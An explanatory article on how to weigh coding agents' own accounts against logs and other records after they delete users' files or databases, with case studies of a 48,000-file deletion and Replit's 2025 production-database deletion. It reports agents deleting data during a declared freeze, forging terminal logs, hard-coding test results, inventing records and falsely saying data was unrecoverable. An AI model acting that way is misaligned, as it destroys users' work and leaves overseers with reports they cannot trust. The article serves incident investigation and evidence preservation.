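# Coding agents' own accounts and the recorded evidence after destructive incidents

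## An agent's account and the records of a destructive action

Coding agents, which use a large language model to do software work by running commands on a computer, sometimes delete files or databases that their users still need. The user then usually asks the same agent what happened, so the first description of the damage comes from the program that caused it.

Users of Replit, an online service for building software, and of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had destructive incidents with coding agents in July 2025, as did the software company PocketOS in April 2026. Asking the agent what happened is a natural first step because it answers in seconds and quite often nobody was watching while the commands ran. People also depend on agents' reports for routine work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe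 developers who hand off a task and come back to a report, which becomes "the primary account of what has changed". They call false or unsupported claims about the agent's own work unfaithful, and found at least one such claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they sampled from real coding sessions.

Anyone who has to establish what an agent destroyed needs to distinguish the agent's account from the records. An account is any text in which the agent describes what it did, why it did it, or what state things are now in. A record is a trace that software other than the language model wrote, such as a logged command, a file's timestamp or a hosting company's log of requests. Only an account depends on how the model worded things, though many accounts are accurate and a careless reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate record.

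### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". A second program, the harness, surrounds the model, runs commands for it and hands back the results. Gemini CLI, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses, and so is OpenAI's Codex CLI, whose inner cycle Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out in detail. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives nearly the same sequence for Claude Code:

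1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the conversation so far and the user's new request. The user wrote the request. The harness supplied most of the rest, though the conversation so far includes the model's own earlier messages.
2. The model writes a reply. The reply can contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to edit a file, say, or to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, such as `rm notes.txt`, which deletes a file). All of this text is the model's.
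3. The harness checks whether its permission settings allow the call, and if they do, it runs it. Any deletion happens at this step, and the operating system or a remote service carries it out.
4. The harness collects whatever the command printed and appends it to the conversation as text. Software other than the model wrote this part.
5. The model receives the longer conversation and writes again. If it writes another tool call, the cycle goes back to step 3. If it writes only a message, the turn is over and the user sees that message. The model wrote it.

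The model cannot look at the disk or the database, so it relies on the text returned in step 4. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, so the model may write a confident paragraph based on a blank result. The loop, as Bolin and Anthropic describe it, has no step that compares the final message with the log before the user reads it.

In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks the model to fix failing tests in one file. The model has the harness run the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one, and has the harness run the tests again. All three pass, and the model writes, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." This statement matches the log of the second run, but the model could have written it without that run, and the user would have seen the same message.

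A model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness shortens a conversation when it grows too large. In an early version of Codex, Bolin explains, the model wrote a summary and the harness used it as the starting point for later turns. Claude Code also summarizes long conversations, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. If a user asks about a command from before that point, the model may be answering from a summary, which is itself an account, without access to the original output.

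### Why a transcript is a mixed document

The harness usually saves the session. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. The log of Meta's in-house agent, as Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe it, strings together user messages, the model's messages, its actions and what came back from each action. A session transcript of this sort looks like one continuous document, but it has several writers. An invented session of five lines is enough to see it:

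| Line | Content | Written by | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Clear the temporary files out of the build folder." | the user | request |
| 2 | "I'll remove the leftover .tmp files." | the model | plan |
| 3 | `rm -f build/*.tmp` | the model; the harness logged it and ran it | record of the command |
| 4 | No output. Exit code 0. | the shell and the harness | record of the result |
| 5 | "Deleted 3 temporary files." | the model | account |

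The exit code in line 4 is the number a program returns when it finishes, and by convention zero means success. It is weak confirmation of line 5, because `rm` with the `-f` option also returns zero when there was nothing to delete. Lines 3 and 4 are as consistent with thirty deleted files, or none, as with three. No record in the session supports the number three. A listing of the folder before and after the command would have shown how many files were deleted.

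Counts like this appear in real sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' closing reports with logged tool calls and found claims such as "modified 39 files" where the log held a handful of writes. They separate the two kinds of text much as the table does. The plan and the report are narration, while the harness records the log as the calls are made and the agent "does not compose it".

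The output recorded in a transcript can still contain the model's own words, because the model writes the command inside each call. For example, if it runs `echo "Backup complete"`, a command that prints the words it is given, "Backup complete" appears in the transcript where any program's output would, with an exit code of zero beside it. This is a genuine record that an `echo` command ran, but there may be no backup.

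An agent's message can also contain text that imitates a log. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among public bug reports about coding tools, and in 53 of them the agent had produced forged evidence such as fake terminal logs. One agent invented a history of code changes. Another said that it had reverted a configuration file and that a comparison showed no changes, but its changes were still in place. The sample includes only failures that users found bad enough to report, so it can't show how common forgery is in general. The 53 cases are still reason enough to treat terminal output inside a message as the agent's account until an investigator finds the matching tool call.

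Finding that match depends mostly on format. Bolin's examples show that Codex stores a call and its output as separate items that share an identifying number. Output that the model typed into a message has no matching call. In the message stream of Anthropic's developer kit, tool results have the type "user" because they go back to the model as input, so the label does not mean that a person typed the text. A tool call should be read with its result, because the call alone does not prove that anything ran. When a permission rule or the user refuses a call, the harness returns a rejection message instead of a result. If a user cancels a command halfway, a deletion may have removed some files and left others.

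### Databases, tokens, version control and backups

Much of what agents destroy lies outside the folder they work in. A company that runs an online service typically keeps at least two databases. The production database is live and holds customers' real data. The development database holds test data, and programmers use it to try out changes. The two can have the same structure and accept the same commands, and often only the address and password in a settings file distinguish them. A command that would be harmless on the development database can therefore destroy customers' data if it runs on the production database.

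Agents often reach such systems through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. An API token is a string of characters that works as a password. Anyone who sends a valid token gets its permissions, including permission to delete if the token's owner granted it. The hosting company may log the request, the time and the token. This log is valuable because the agent didn't write it, but the token alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent or a person sent the request.

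Version control stores successive versions of a project's files, and most programmers use a program called Git for it. Each saved version is called a commit. Git can restore a deleted file from an earlier commit that contains it, as long as the stored history survives. It cannot restore a file that nobody ever committed, and it normally doesn't store live databases. For databases, people rely on backups, which are separate copies made at a particular moment. Restoring a backup returns the data to its state at that moment and loses any later changes, and a backup stored alongside the original can be lost in the same deletion.

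Many agent products also save checkpoints, which are earlier states of a project that the user can restore. Restoring one is called a rollback. Checkpoints differ in what they cover. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that its checkpoints cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. So even if an agent offers rollback, a database deletion may not be reversible.

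### Four kinds of claim

After a data loss, an agent might write a message like this invented one: "I deleted the orders table. The rest of the database is intact. There is no backup, so the data is gone for good. I assumed I was connected to the development database." Each of the four sentences makes a different kind of claim and needs different evidence.

An action claim is a statement that the agent did or did not do something, such as "I deleted the orders table." The logged tool call and its result can confirm this claim, as can the provider's log if the request went to a remote service. Negative action claims, such as "I did not touch the customer table," are harder to confirm because they require a log with no gaps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count a negative claim as supported when no log entry involves the item in question. This rule is sensible for direct commands but risky for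 scripts, because a single logged command can start a clean-up script that makes hundreds of deletions, none of which appear in the log.

"The rest of the database is intact" is a state claim, meaning that it describes how things stand now, so the log of the deletion is not enough to verify it. Someone has to check by running a query, a folder listing or a test after the last change. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found this step missing in several claims they checked by hand. In one session, the report included the claim "All tests pass", but the logged commands only searched the text of the test files.

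An agent can run a genuine check on the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues therefore require that the evidence match the claim's object, conditions and state. In one of their cases, an agent sent off a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The log did contain a healthy result, but it came from an older version of the program, and the new one had not yet started. After a deletion, an agent could make the same mistake by relying on a reassuring query result from the development database.

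"There is no backup, so the data is gone for good" is a recovery claim, a statement about whether and how lost data can be restored. The records needed to check it, such as the provider's list of backups, its retention rules, and copies on other machines, have often never appeared in the model's conversation. A failed restore command shows only that one route failed with one set of permissions. A listed backup suggests that the data can be recovered, but the best confirmation is a completed restore to a separate place, where someone can inspect the data without overwriting anything.

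The last sentence, "I assumed I was connected to the development database", is a claim about why the agent acted, and no record can confirm it directly. The harness logs the model's input and output text, but the computation between them doesn't store a reason that someone could retrieve later. When a user asks why, the answer may be correct, but the model writes it as new text based on the conversation so far, including the question, in the same way it writes everything else.

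Some models write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning has the advantage of predating the damage, but it is still the model's text, and often little of it survives. Codex, for example, stores a short summary next to an encrypted block. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, with a median length of 40 characters.

Outside observers are not much better at identifying causes. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's work. The model could not reliably determine a cause from the log in 26.85% of all episodes and 48.17% of those involving inaccurate self-reporting. The causes it did assign are also uncertain, since two human annotators agreed on the cause in only 65% of a sample. Al Hasan and Biswas are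 similarly cautious about causes. They label some outputs "deception" but state that they use the word to describe a pattern in the output, without making any claim about the model's intent.

Investigators can use the records to check the factual claims in an agent's explanation of its motive. If the production database's address appeared in a command's output shortly before the deletion, the model's context contained text that contradicted the assumption it later described. If nothing in the session identified the database, the log can show little more than that the explanation is possible.

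## Securing and reading the records after a loss

All of these checks depend on the records surviving. People often destroy records in the first minutes after a loss through natural reactions such as closing the window, restarting the computer, telling the agent to undo the damage or installing recovery software. The steps below are ordered to avoid this.

### The first hour

1. Stop the agent and everything it started. Interrupting the model does not always end its commands. On Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe, in *Claude deleted my one week work!*, quoted an agent's admission that its delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes. The figure is the agent's own, but a deletion that slow leaves time to save something. Closing the window may not stop it. SoluTerminal's *Running Claude Code and Codex on Windows* (2026) recommends tmux, a program that keeps a terminal session running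 after its window closes, and Anthropic mentions background tasks in Claude Code that carry over into a new session. The user should save the operating system's list of running processes, end the ones the agent started, and leave the terminal window open, since it may hold output that no file contains. Restarting is also risky. According to SoluTerminal, the Windows system for running Linux tools can empty its temporary folder, `/tmp`, at every start.

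2. Stop writing to the affected disk or database. An operating system usually deletes a file by removing its entry and marking the space as free, so the contents may survive until something overwrites them. (Solid-state drives often clear freed space on their own, which shortens the time available.) The user who wrote in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* lost about 700 GB from the C: drive, repaired the operating system, and only then turned to recovery software. A repair of that kind writes system files onto the drive that held the lost ones. Everything saved in the later steps should therefore go to an external disk or another machine. With a database, someone should take the application offline, or new orders will arrive in a half-empty database and complicate the restore.

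3. Copy the session transcript out of the tool. It is often the only record that connects a command with the request that led to it. It may also contain the text of files that the agent read or wrote. The developer in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* recovered most of his data from Git, the package manager Nix and session logs. The user should copy the file itself, because a summary that the agent writes is another account. On Replit the conversation should be saved before any rollback, which may discard it too.

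4. Save the shell output, the version-control state and the timestamps. The text in the terminal window goes into a file. Git keeps its history in a hidden folder, `.git`, and a copy of the whole folder should come before any Git command in the project, because some of those commands change it. For the folders that remain, the user should save a listing with full dates and times before copying them, since an ordinary copy can give files new dates.

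5. Ask the hosting provider to keep its logs and backups. The request should give the name of the database or server, the time with its time zone, and the token that the agent used, identified by its name and never by its secret value. An empty list of backups is no reason to skip this step. In the case that Ferreira, in *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup*, described, the deletion took the recovery snapshots along with the database. If the whole loss is on a hosted system, this step should come straight after the first.

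6. Only then question the agent or attempt a repair. More messages lengthen the conversation, and the harness may replace the earlier part with a summary. The agent may also start repairing things unasked. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a Cursor user reported that several copies of the agent had overwritten one another's edits, and that the attempted recovery then wiped earlier work that nobody had committed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* concerns an agent that wiped a home directory while trying to undo an error.

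The processes in the first step include the editor. In *Cursor keeps re-writing many files in my project for no apparent reason*, a user restored files that an agent session had left empty, and Cursor then rewrote about 100 of them every five minutes with identical content. The post is largely the agent's own account, but it cites output from `fatrace`, a Linux tool that lists which program is writing to which file, and that output listed Cursor's main process. A user who copies files during such rewrites may save half-written versions, and the modification times will be those of the latest rewrite.

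### Where the tools keep transcripts

*I investigated the storage location and retention period* (tsukuboshi, 2026) reports that Claude Code stores its session files under `~/.claude/projects/`, where `~` is the user's home directory, in a folder whose name encodes the working directory. Each file is named after the session's identifier and is in JSONL format, with one structured entry per line.

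Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default, as tsukuboshi learned while looking for a conversation more than a month old. Willison (2025) found no way to turn the deletion off entirely, but the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting postpones it, and he suggests a value of 99999, or about 274 years. If the loss is discovered weeks later, it is safest to copy the folder before opening Claude Code again, because the program may delete old sessions when it starts.

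The rest of `~/.claude` is also worth copying. According to Anthropic, it contains prompt history, file snapshots, caches and logs. The unofficial *Claude Code Data Structures* (2026) describes a single file, `history.jsonl`, that holds the prompts from all sessions, so the wording of a user's request might survive even if the transcript is lost.

According to *Claude Code Transcript Format*, another unofficial description, each entry has a time, the working directory, the Git branch, its own identifier and the identifier of the message before it. An investigator can use these identifiers to trace the session through the file, and one that points to a missing entry suggests that part of the session is gone. The results of tool calls carry an error flag. Where the harness has shortened the conversation, a message that always opens with the same words marks the place. Any entries before it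 are the original exchange, which the model may no longer have had in its context.

The other tools' transcript locations are less settled and can change from one version to the next. Codex and Gemini CLI have also kept sessions in hidden folders of the home directory, under `~/.codex` and `~/.gemini`, and Cursor has kept its chats in a local database among its application data. Searching the disk for files that changed during the session is a quick way to find the transcript. Anyone relying on a retention period should check the documentation for the installed version. Replit's workspace runs in a browser, so the user may have to save the page or copy the conversation by hand.

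Cursor users should also note the request ID while the chat is still open. Dmitry_Razumovskiy filed *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* on a bug-report form with fields for the program's version, the model, and a request ID "with privacy disabled".

Some developers install a separate tool that captures sessions as they happen, which helps only if it was running before the loss. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions captured by two such tools, SpecStory and Entire. SpecStory exports chat histories as timestamped text files to `.specstory/history/` inside the project. Entire logs sessions with command-line agents, and the study used public logs from developers who had opted in.

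The exports also have gaps. SpecStory's do not record the model used, and its early ones do not name the agent either. In Tang and colleagues' data, the agent is unknown for 9,114 of the 14,789 SpecStory sessions, or about 62%. Some logs in the study lacked traces of tool calls, so they preserve what the agent wrote to the user but little of what ran. SpecStory's folder sits inside the project, so deleting the project deletes the exports too, unless someone has pushed them to a remote repository. Many people evidently do push them, since the researchers collected theirs from GitHub.

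### The 48,000-file deletion of September 2026

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his files in 103 seconds. The post is no longer on Reddit, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* quotes from an archived copy. Most of what is known about the incident comes from press reports like TechRadar's.

The developer had asked the agent for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent was to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the last, the agent needed a fresh "mirror", a copy of the files for testing, and had to remove the old one first.

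The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location on the computer. These led to the live working files. According to volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote a clean-up script in Python. The script was meant to skip symbolic links, a different kind of pointer, but it followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to.

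The figure of 48,218 live files comes from subtracting the 7,332 ordinary files in the old mirror, which the agent was right to delete, from the 55,550 files the script removed in total. The reports do not identify the source of the 55,550 figure. If the script kept a running count and printed it, the number is a record, though one that depends on code the model wrote. If the agent worked it out afterwards, it is part of the agent's account. The script may also have counted some files twice if several junctions led to the same folder.

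The site volny.centrum.cz attributes the 103-second figure to "published logs" but does not identify them. That time covers the whole clean-up, including the 7,332 files that were meant to be deleted, while the 48,218 files in the headline are only part of the total. The difference hardly changes the story, but an investigator searching a log for "48,218 files in 103 seconds" would be looking for an entry that may never have existed.

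It is also unclear how many of the 48,218 files were the developer's own work. The script deleted the folders `.git/objects`, `.git/refs` and `.git/logs`, which hold Git's stored contents, branch pointers and history of local changes. Git often stores its contents as thousands of small files, and the total may include some of these. Git's index, the list of files it tracks, survived and still listed 7,221 paths. The rest of the 48,218 must have been some mixture of Git's internal files and untracked files, but the published figures do not give the number of each.

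The agent's message to the developer began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." Press reports and Reddit users praised its honesty, and the published details support it, but those words give no number, cause or location. The developer may have learned about the junctions and file counts from the agent's later analysis. If so, both the message and the figures came from the agent, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. The transcript would settle most of this, because it should contain the script and the times when the call started and returned. Windows' journal of file changes could independently confirm the count, if somebody saved it before newer entries replaced the old ones.

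### What each kind of record proves

A transcript is good evidence of the command the model wrote and the text that came back. Sometimes the command alone is enough to explain a loss. In December 2025 Willison (2025) quoted a session in which Claude read the log of a user who had lost most of the files on a Mac and found `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` is the home directory. In *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a repost of the user's own text, Claude then lists what the command "would wipe out", from the desktop to the stored passwords. Claude derived this list from the command, so it is not an inventory of what was deleted. The list also includes `~/.claude`, the folder where Claude Code keeps its transcripts.

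In other cases the command text is misleading. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent that mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. Because the `~` was not in quotation marks, the shell replaced it with the path of the home directory before running `rm`. The transcript would show the same command whichever folder was deleted. The working directory, any variables and the type of shell all affect what a command does, so they need to be saved with it.

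A transcript records even less about what a script did, as the junctions case shows, because the harness logs only the call that started the script and whatever the script prints. If the script prints every deletion, the harness may cut the middle of the output, and that part is then missing from the model's context too. An investigator who sees the word "truncated", a row of dots or a suspiciously round number of lines should check the original output. An exported copy can also be shorter than the original. Tang and colleagues, for instance, shortened long agent turns to between 500 and 5,000 characters before analysing them.

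Some commands may never appear in the transcript because the model did not request them. Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported that Cursor had run `git stash` and `git reset HEAD` during an agent session, which removed all his uncommitted changes from the project. Cursor's support staff replied that an internal editor operation appeared to have run the commands without asking. They expected his changes to be in Git's stash, which stores work that someone has set aside.

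Shell history is the list of commands that a person has typed at a terminal. Agents usually run commands in shells that do not add to this list, so an agent may have run a deletion that does not appear in it. The list can still help show what a person did in the same period. Bash, a widely used shell, normally saves the list only when the session ends, so a user should print the history of every open terminal window before closing any of them.

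The file system shows what exists now. A folder's modification time changes when an entry is added or removed, so a surviving folder's modification time is the latest that an addition or removal could have happened. Later activity overwrites this time. The file system does not normally record which program made a change, and a tool such as `fatrace` records file activity only while it is running. Different commands can also leave a folder in the same final state, so that state is poor evidence of what ran.

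Git's most useful record here is the reflog, a local log of when a branch or the current position moved. A hard reset, which discards uncommitted changes to tracked files, leaves an entry in the reflog. Neither a plain `rm` nor `git clean`, which deletes untracked files, leaves one.

The reflog also does not identify the program responsible, so even a careful investigation can blame the wrong one. In March 2026 a Claude Code user found that resets were discarding uncommitted work every ten minutes. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, blamed Claude Code and called the evidence thorough. The evidence included more than 95 reflog entries at exact ten-minute intervals, lock files with matching times, and a check that found only Claude Code touching the repository. The user later traced the resets to one of their own tools, which was running on the same machine for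 testing. The reflog had correctly recorded the resets and their times, but stopping Claude Code for 15 minutes would have shown that they continued without it.

A database log may contain the statement that deleted the data, with the time and the account that sent it, depending on the settings in place before the loss. PostgreSQL, a common database program, does not log successful statements by default. If the agent connected with the same user name and password as the application, the log may not show which of them sent the statement. If the log was stored only on a server that the agent deleted, it is lost too.

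Neither the agent nor the user can normally edit the hosting provider's log, and it can show requests sent by a script that don't appear in the transcript. It seldom records commands run on the user's own computer. How long the provider keeps the log depends on the service and often on the customer's plan.

Several of these records are often stored near the data they describe. In the September case, Git's logs were in the folder that the script emptied, and on the Mac the transcripts were in the home directory. Before relying on any of these records, an investigator should check whether the deletion covered the log's location, because if it did, a short or empty log means very little.

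| Record | What it proves | What it misses | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The command the model wrote, when, in which folder, and the output the harness returned | What a script did internally; how the shell expanded the command; text cut from long output; operations the editor ran itself | Automatic deletion (30 days by default in Claude Code); a rollback; deletion of the home directory |
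| Capture-tool export (SpecStory, Entire) | The conversation, with times, in a copy outside the agent's own storage | The model's name, in SpecStory; tool calls, in some logs | Deletion of the project folder, if nobody pushed a copy |
| Shell history | Commands that a person typed | Most commands that an agent ran | Closing a window before the shell saves its list |
| File system | What exists now and when a folder last changed | Which program made the change; earlier states | New writes, restarts that clear temporary folders, copying without dates |
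| Git | Committed contents; resets and other movements, with their times | Files nobody committed or staged; plain deletions; which program ran the command | Deletion of `.git`; clean-up of old entries |
| Database log | The statement, its time and the database account, if logging was on | Who was using a shared account; statements outside the log settings | Deletion of the server; replacement of old log files |
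| Provider log | Requests that reached the provider, with time and token | Commands on the user's machine; whether a person or an agent held the token | Expiry of the provider's retention period |

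## Testing a claim that data cannot be recovered: the Replit database deletion

Someone who believes lost data is gone for good may stop looking for it while a usable backup still exists. In July 2025, this nearly happened to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Replit's agent deleted the data behind an app he was building and told him a rollback could not restore it, but the rollback worked.

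Lemkin had been posting about the project on X, with screenshots of the agent's messages, and most of the press coverage relies on those posts. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

### The incident in dated order

*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) gives a timeline built from the posts, in which Lemkin began on 10 July. Lemkin is not a programmer and directed the agent in plain English, a practice known as vibe coding. On 13 July he complained that the agent had added invented people to the database and overwritten it without asking. On 14 July he complained again of made-up data. By 16 July the agent had admitted that some of its test results came from values typed into the code, and Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* quotes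 it describing its own conduct as "lazy and deceptive".

Lemkin then told the agent to stop making changes, which the agent called a "code and action freeze" in its messages. During a code freeze at a software company, nobody may change the program, and the company can enforce this by withdrawing permissions. Lemkin had only written instructions. One was in `replit.md`, a file of standing directions for the agent. It read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to a message quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*. Nothing on the platform blocked commands that broke this rule.

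In an 18 July post headed "Day 9", Lemkin wrote that he had rewritten the app's core pages the day before, and that the agent had then deleted the production database. According to Rebholz, he worked past midnight, so the deletion probably happened late on 17 July or early on 18 July. Lemkin was not watching at the time and came back to an empty database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes the warning he posted about what would follow if Replit had deleted it "between my last session and now".

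The agent first wrote that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared the data since Lemkin's last login. It did not mention a command. It later wrote, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze," in a screenshot quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). It gave the command as `npm run db:push`. Lemkin asked it to rate the damage on a 100-point scale, and it answered 95. When he asked why it had happened, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

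The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Lemkin reported this in a post on 18 July, where he also said that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on 20 July. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", called this unacceptable, and said Replit had backups and a one-click restore. He had contacted Lemkin on the morning of Friday 18 July.

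Some dates in the coverage differ by a day. The Register, for example, dates the rollback post to 19 July, while LatestLY's copy is dated 18 July. Time zones probably explain this, but an investigator who mixed the two sources could conclude that Lemkin waited a day before trying the rollback.

### The agent's statements and the evidence for them

| What the agent wrote | Kind of claim | Independent evidence |
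|---|---|---|
| It deleted the database | Action | Masad confirmed that the agent deleted production data |
| It ran `npm run db:push` | Action | Nothing public |
| It ignored an instruction to make no changes | Action | Lemkin says that he gave such instructions repeatedly; the file and the full chat are not public |
| The database appears empty | State | Lemkin found the records gone |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies | State (what the database held before) | Nothing public; SaaStr later repeated the figures |
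| Rollback does not cover databases | Recovery | Refuted by Replit's documentation and by the rollback |
| All versions of the database are destroyed | Recovery, resting on an action claim | Refuted by the rollback |
| It panicked | Motive | No record could confirm it directly |

The agent's rating of 95 out of 100 is a judgement on an undefined scale, so it fits none of these kinds. It does not measure how much data was missing, and the agent gave it while also describing the loss as permanent.

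The record counts should be cited with their source. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported records for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, gives 1,206 and 1,196 and attributes the figures to Lemkin. Both sets of figures match the agent's message, where the second number has a plus sign. This is odd because a database query returns an exact count. Lemkin's company kept the plus sign when it described the incident in SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, so it may have copied the figures from the agent without counting the restored rows. The figures are plausible, but nobody has published a count made after the rollback, which would have been easy to do.

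### Which command removed the rows

Masad's statement is the best outside evidence about the deletion, because Replit could inspect its own systems. It confirms in general terms what the agent did but does not name a command or cite a log. According to NDTV, Masad also promised a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit had evidently not finished investigating by 20 July. The agent's own account is the only public source that identifies the command that removed the rows.

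Even a log entry for `npm run db:push` would not be enough to establish whether the command destroyed data. `npm run` runs whatever command is stored under the given name in the project's `package.json` file. In many projects, `db:push` starts a tool that changes the tables in a database to match a description in the code. The tool can destroy data when it removes or rebuilds a table, but it normally leaves the rows alone if the table already matches. An investigator would therefore also need the `package.json` entry, the table descriptions as they stood when the command ran, and the command's output.

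The order of events in the agent's explanation is also a problem. According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote that it detected what looked like an empty database, panicked, and ran the command. SaaStr's article also puts "empty database queries" before the destructive commands. If the queries came back empty before `db:push` ran, either the rows were already gone or the queries failed to find them, perhaps because they were run on the wrong table. If the rows were already gone, some earlier action had removed them, and the agent confessed to the wrong command.

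Earlier actions of that kind are plausible. Lemkin had already complained on 13 July of an overwritten database. The Register also reports that he later found Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test, a small automatic check of one part of a program, without deleting a database. Test programs often clear tables so that every run starts from the same state. `db:push` remains the most likely cause because the agent named it and it can do this damage, but the public evidence is too limited to establish that.

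Replit probably could have determined whether the command deleted the records. Neon, the company that supplied the databases for Replit apps, describes a system that tracks every data change and keeps the history, typically for up to seven days. Within that period, Replit could open a separate copy of a database as it stood at any chosen moment. Someone with access could have compared the row counts in copies from just before and just after the command. If only the earlier copy held the records, that would be strong evidence that the command deleted them. If both were empty, the next step would be to check earlier copies. With a seven-day limit, this evidence would have expired around 25 July unless somebody saved it.

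### What "panicked" could mean

Panic in a person is a state of fear that interferes with judgement. The published material contains no evidence of a comparable state inside the model, and a screenshot of the word cannot provide that evidence.

"Panicked" could instead loosely describe the agent's behaviour, meaning that it received an unexpected empty result and immediately ran a risky command without checking which database it was connected to or showing Lemkin the change first. A transcript could support or contradict each part of that description, because it would contain the query, its result, any checks before the command, and the times of the calls. If the agent had spent twenty calls investigating before it ran the command, "panicked" would be a poor description even of its behaviour.

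SaaStr's article puts "panicked" in quotation marks but still presents it as the cause of the deletion. Someone writing an incident report would do better to describe the sequence of events, mark the steps that only the agent's account supports, and quote "panicked" separately as the agent's reply when Lemkin asked for a reason.

### Rollback as Replit documented it

Unlike a claim about an agent's motive, a claim that data cannot be recovered is one the user can test, often within minutes. In July 2025 anyone could have started with Replit's public documentation. According to the quick-start guide, as quoted in The Stack, a rollback returned the app to an earlier checkpoint and discarded all later changes, including "any database changes and AI conversation context".

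This function was only about two months old. Replit (2025) announced "time travel" through a project's history in its May release notes, along with previews of earlier checkpoints. According to Neon's description of the same launch, each history entry covered the database as well as the code.

According to the guide, a rollback affected the "entire development environment". For Lemkin's app, this included the production data he had lost, because Replit then used one database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports. The shared database let an agent working on the app delete live records, and it also meant that rolling back the development environment restored them.

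A rollback to a checkpoint from before the deletion would deprive an investigator of the messages in which the agent admitted the deletion, along with any tool calls shown in the chat. Neon adds that a rollback also returned the agent's memory to its state at the checkpoint, so the user could not usefully ask the agent about the deletion afterward. Lemkin's screenshots survived because he had already posted them.

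The practical rule is to export the chat and then try the documented recovery path, whatever the agent says about it. On Replit as it worked in 2025, the user would have done this as follows:

1. Save the whole conversation, with every collapsed command and result opened, and write down the times of the nearest checkpoints.
2. Export whatever the database still contains, since a rollback replaces the current data.
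3. Preview the last checkpoint from when the records were known to exist. According to Neon, a preview ran on a separate copy of the database, so the user could look for the missing records without touching the live one.
4. If the records are there, roll back, count them, and compare the result with any earlier export or report.
5. If they are missing, try an earlier checkpoint and contact Replit's support before the history expires.

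The preview in step 3 directly tests the agent's claim that all versions were destroyed. If the preview contained the records, the claim would be false, and the user would know this before changing anything.

Sometimes the rollback button is unavailable. According to a reply in *Rollback Disabled and Suggestion to Create a New Chat*, a discussion on Replit's forum, the company disabled rollbacks in old chat threads because of how it kept versions of code and databases. A user who found the button greyed out could easily have taken this as confirmation that the data was gone, although the restriction applied to the thread rather than the data.

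Replit has since changed the procedure, so the 2025 instructions would now mislead. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects "Database" under the additional options, and this restores only the development database. Production has a separate restore to a chosen point in time. Someone who followed Lemkin's example today with the default settings would still have an empty database and might conclude that the agent had been right. Workspace members with read-only access could make the same mistake because, according to Replit's *Data Recovery*, they cannot restore a database, but a colleague with edit access can.

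Lemkin got his data back, but it is less clear how completely. He wrote only that the rollback "did work". The Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces the opening of a Fast Company interview article, which reports that Replit was able to recover the data. Neither account gives the checkpoint used, the number of rows restored or the amount of later work lost. Heise online says that he lost around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr and Rebholz both give a similar figure for the time he had spent building the app before the deletion. Heise may have reported that total as a loss.

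### The invented people and the "logs"

Many reports mention about 4,000 people the agent invented, and several connect them with the deletion. SFist's headline, *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), puts the deletion before the invention. In this version, the agent made up thousands of records to hide the missing ones.

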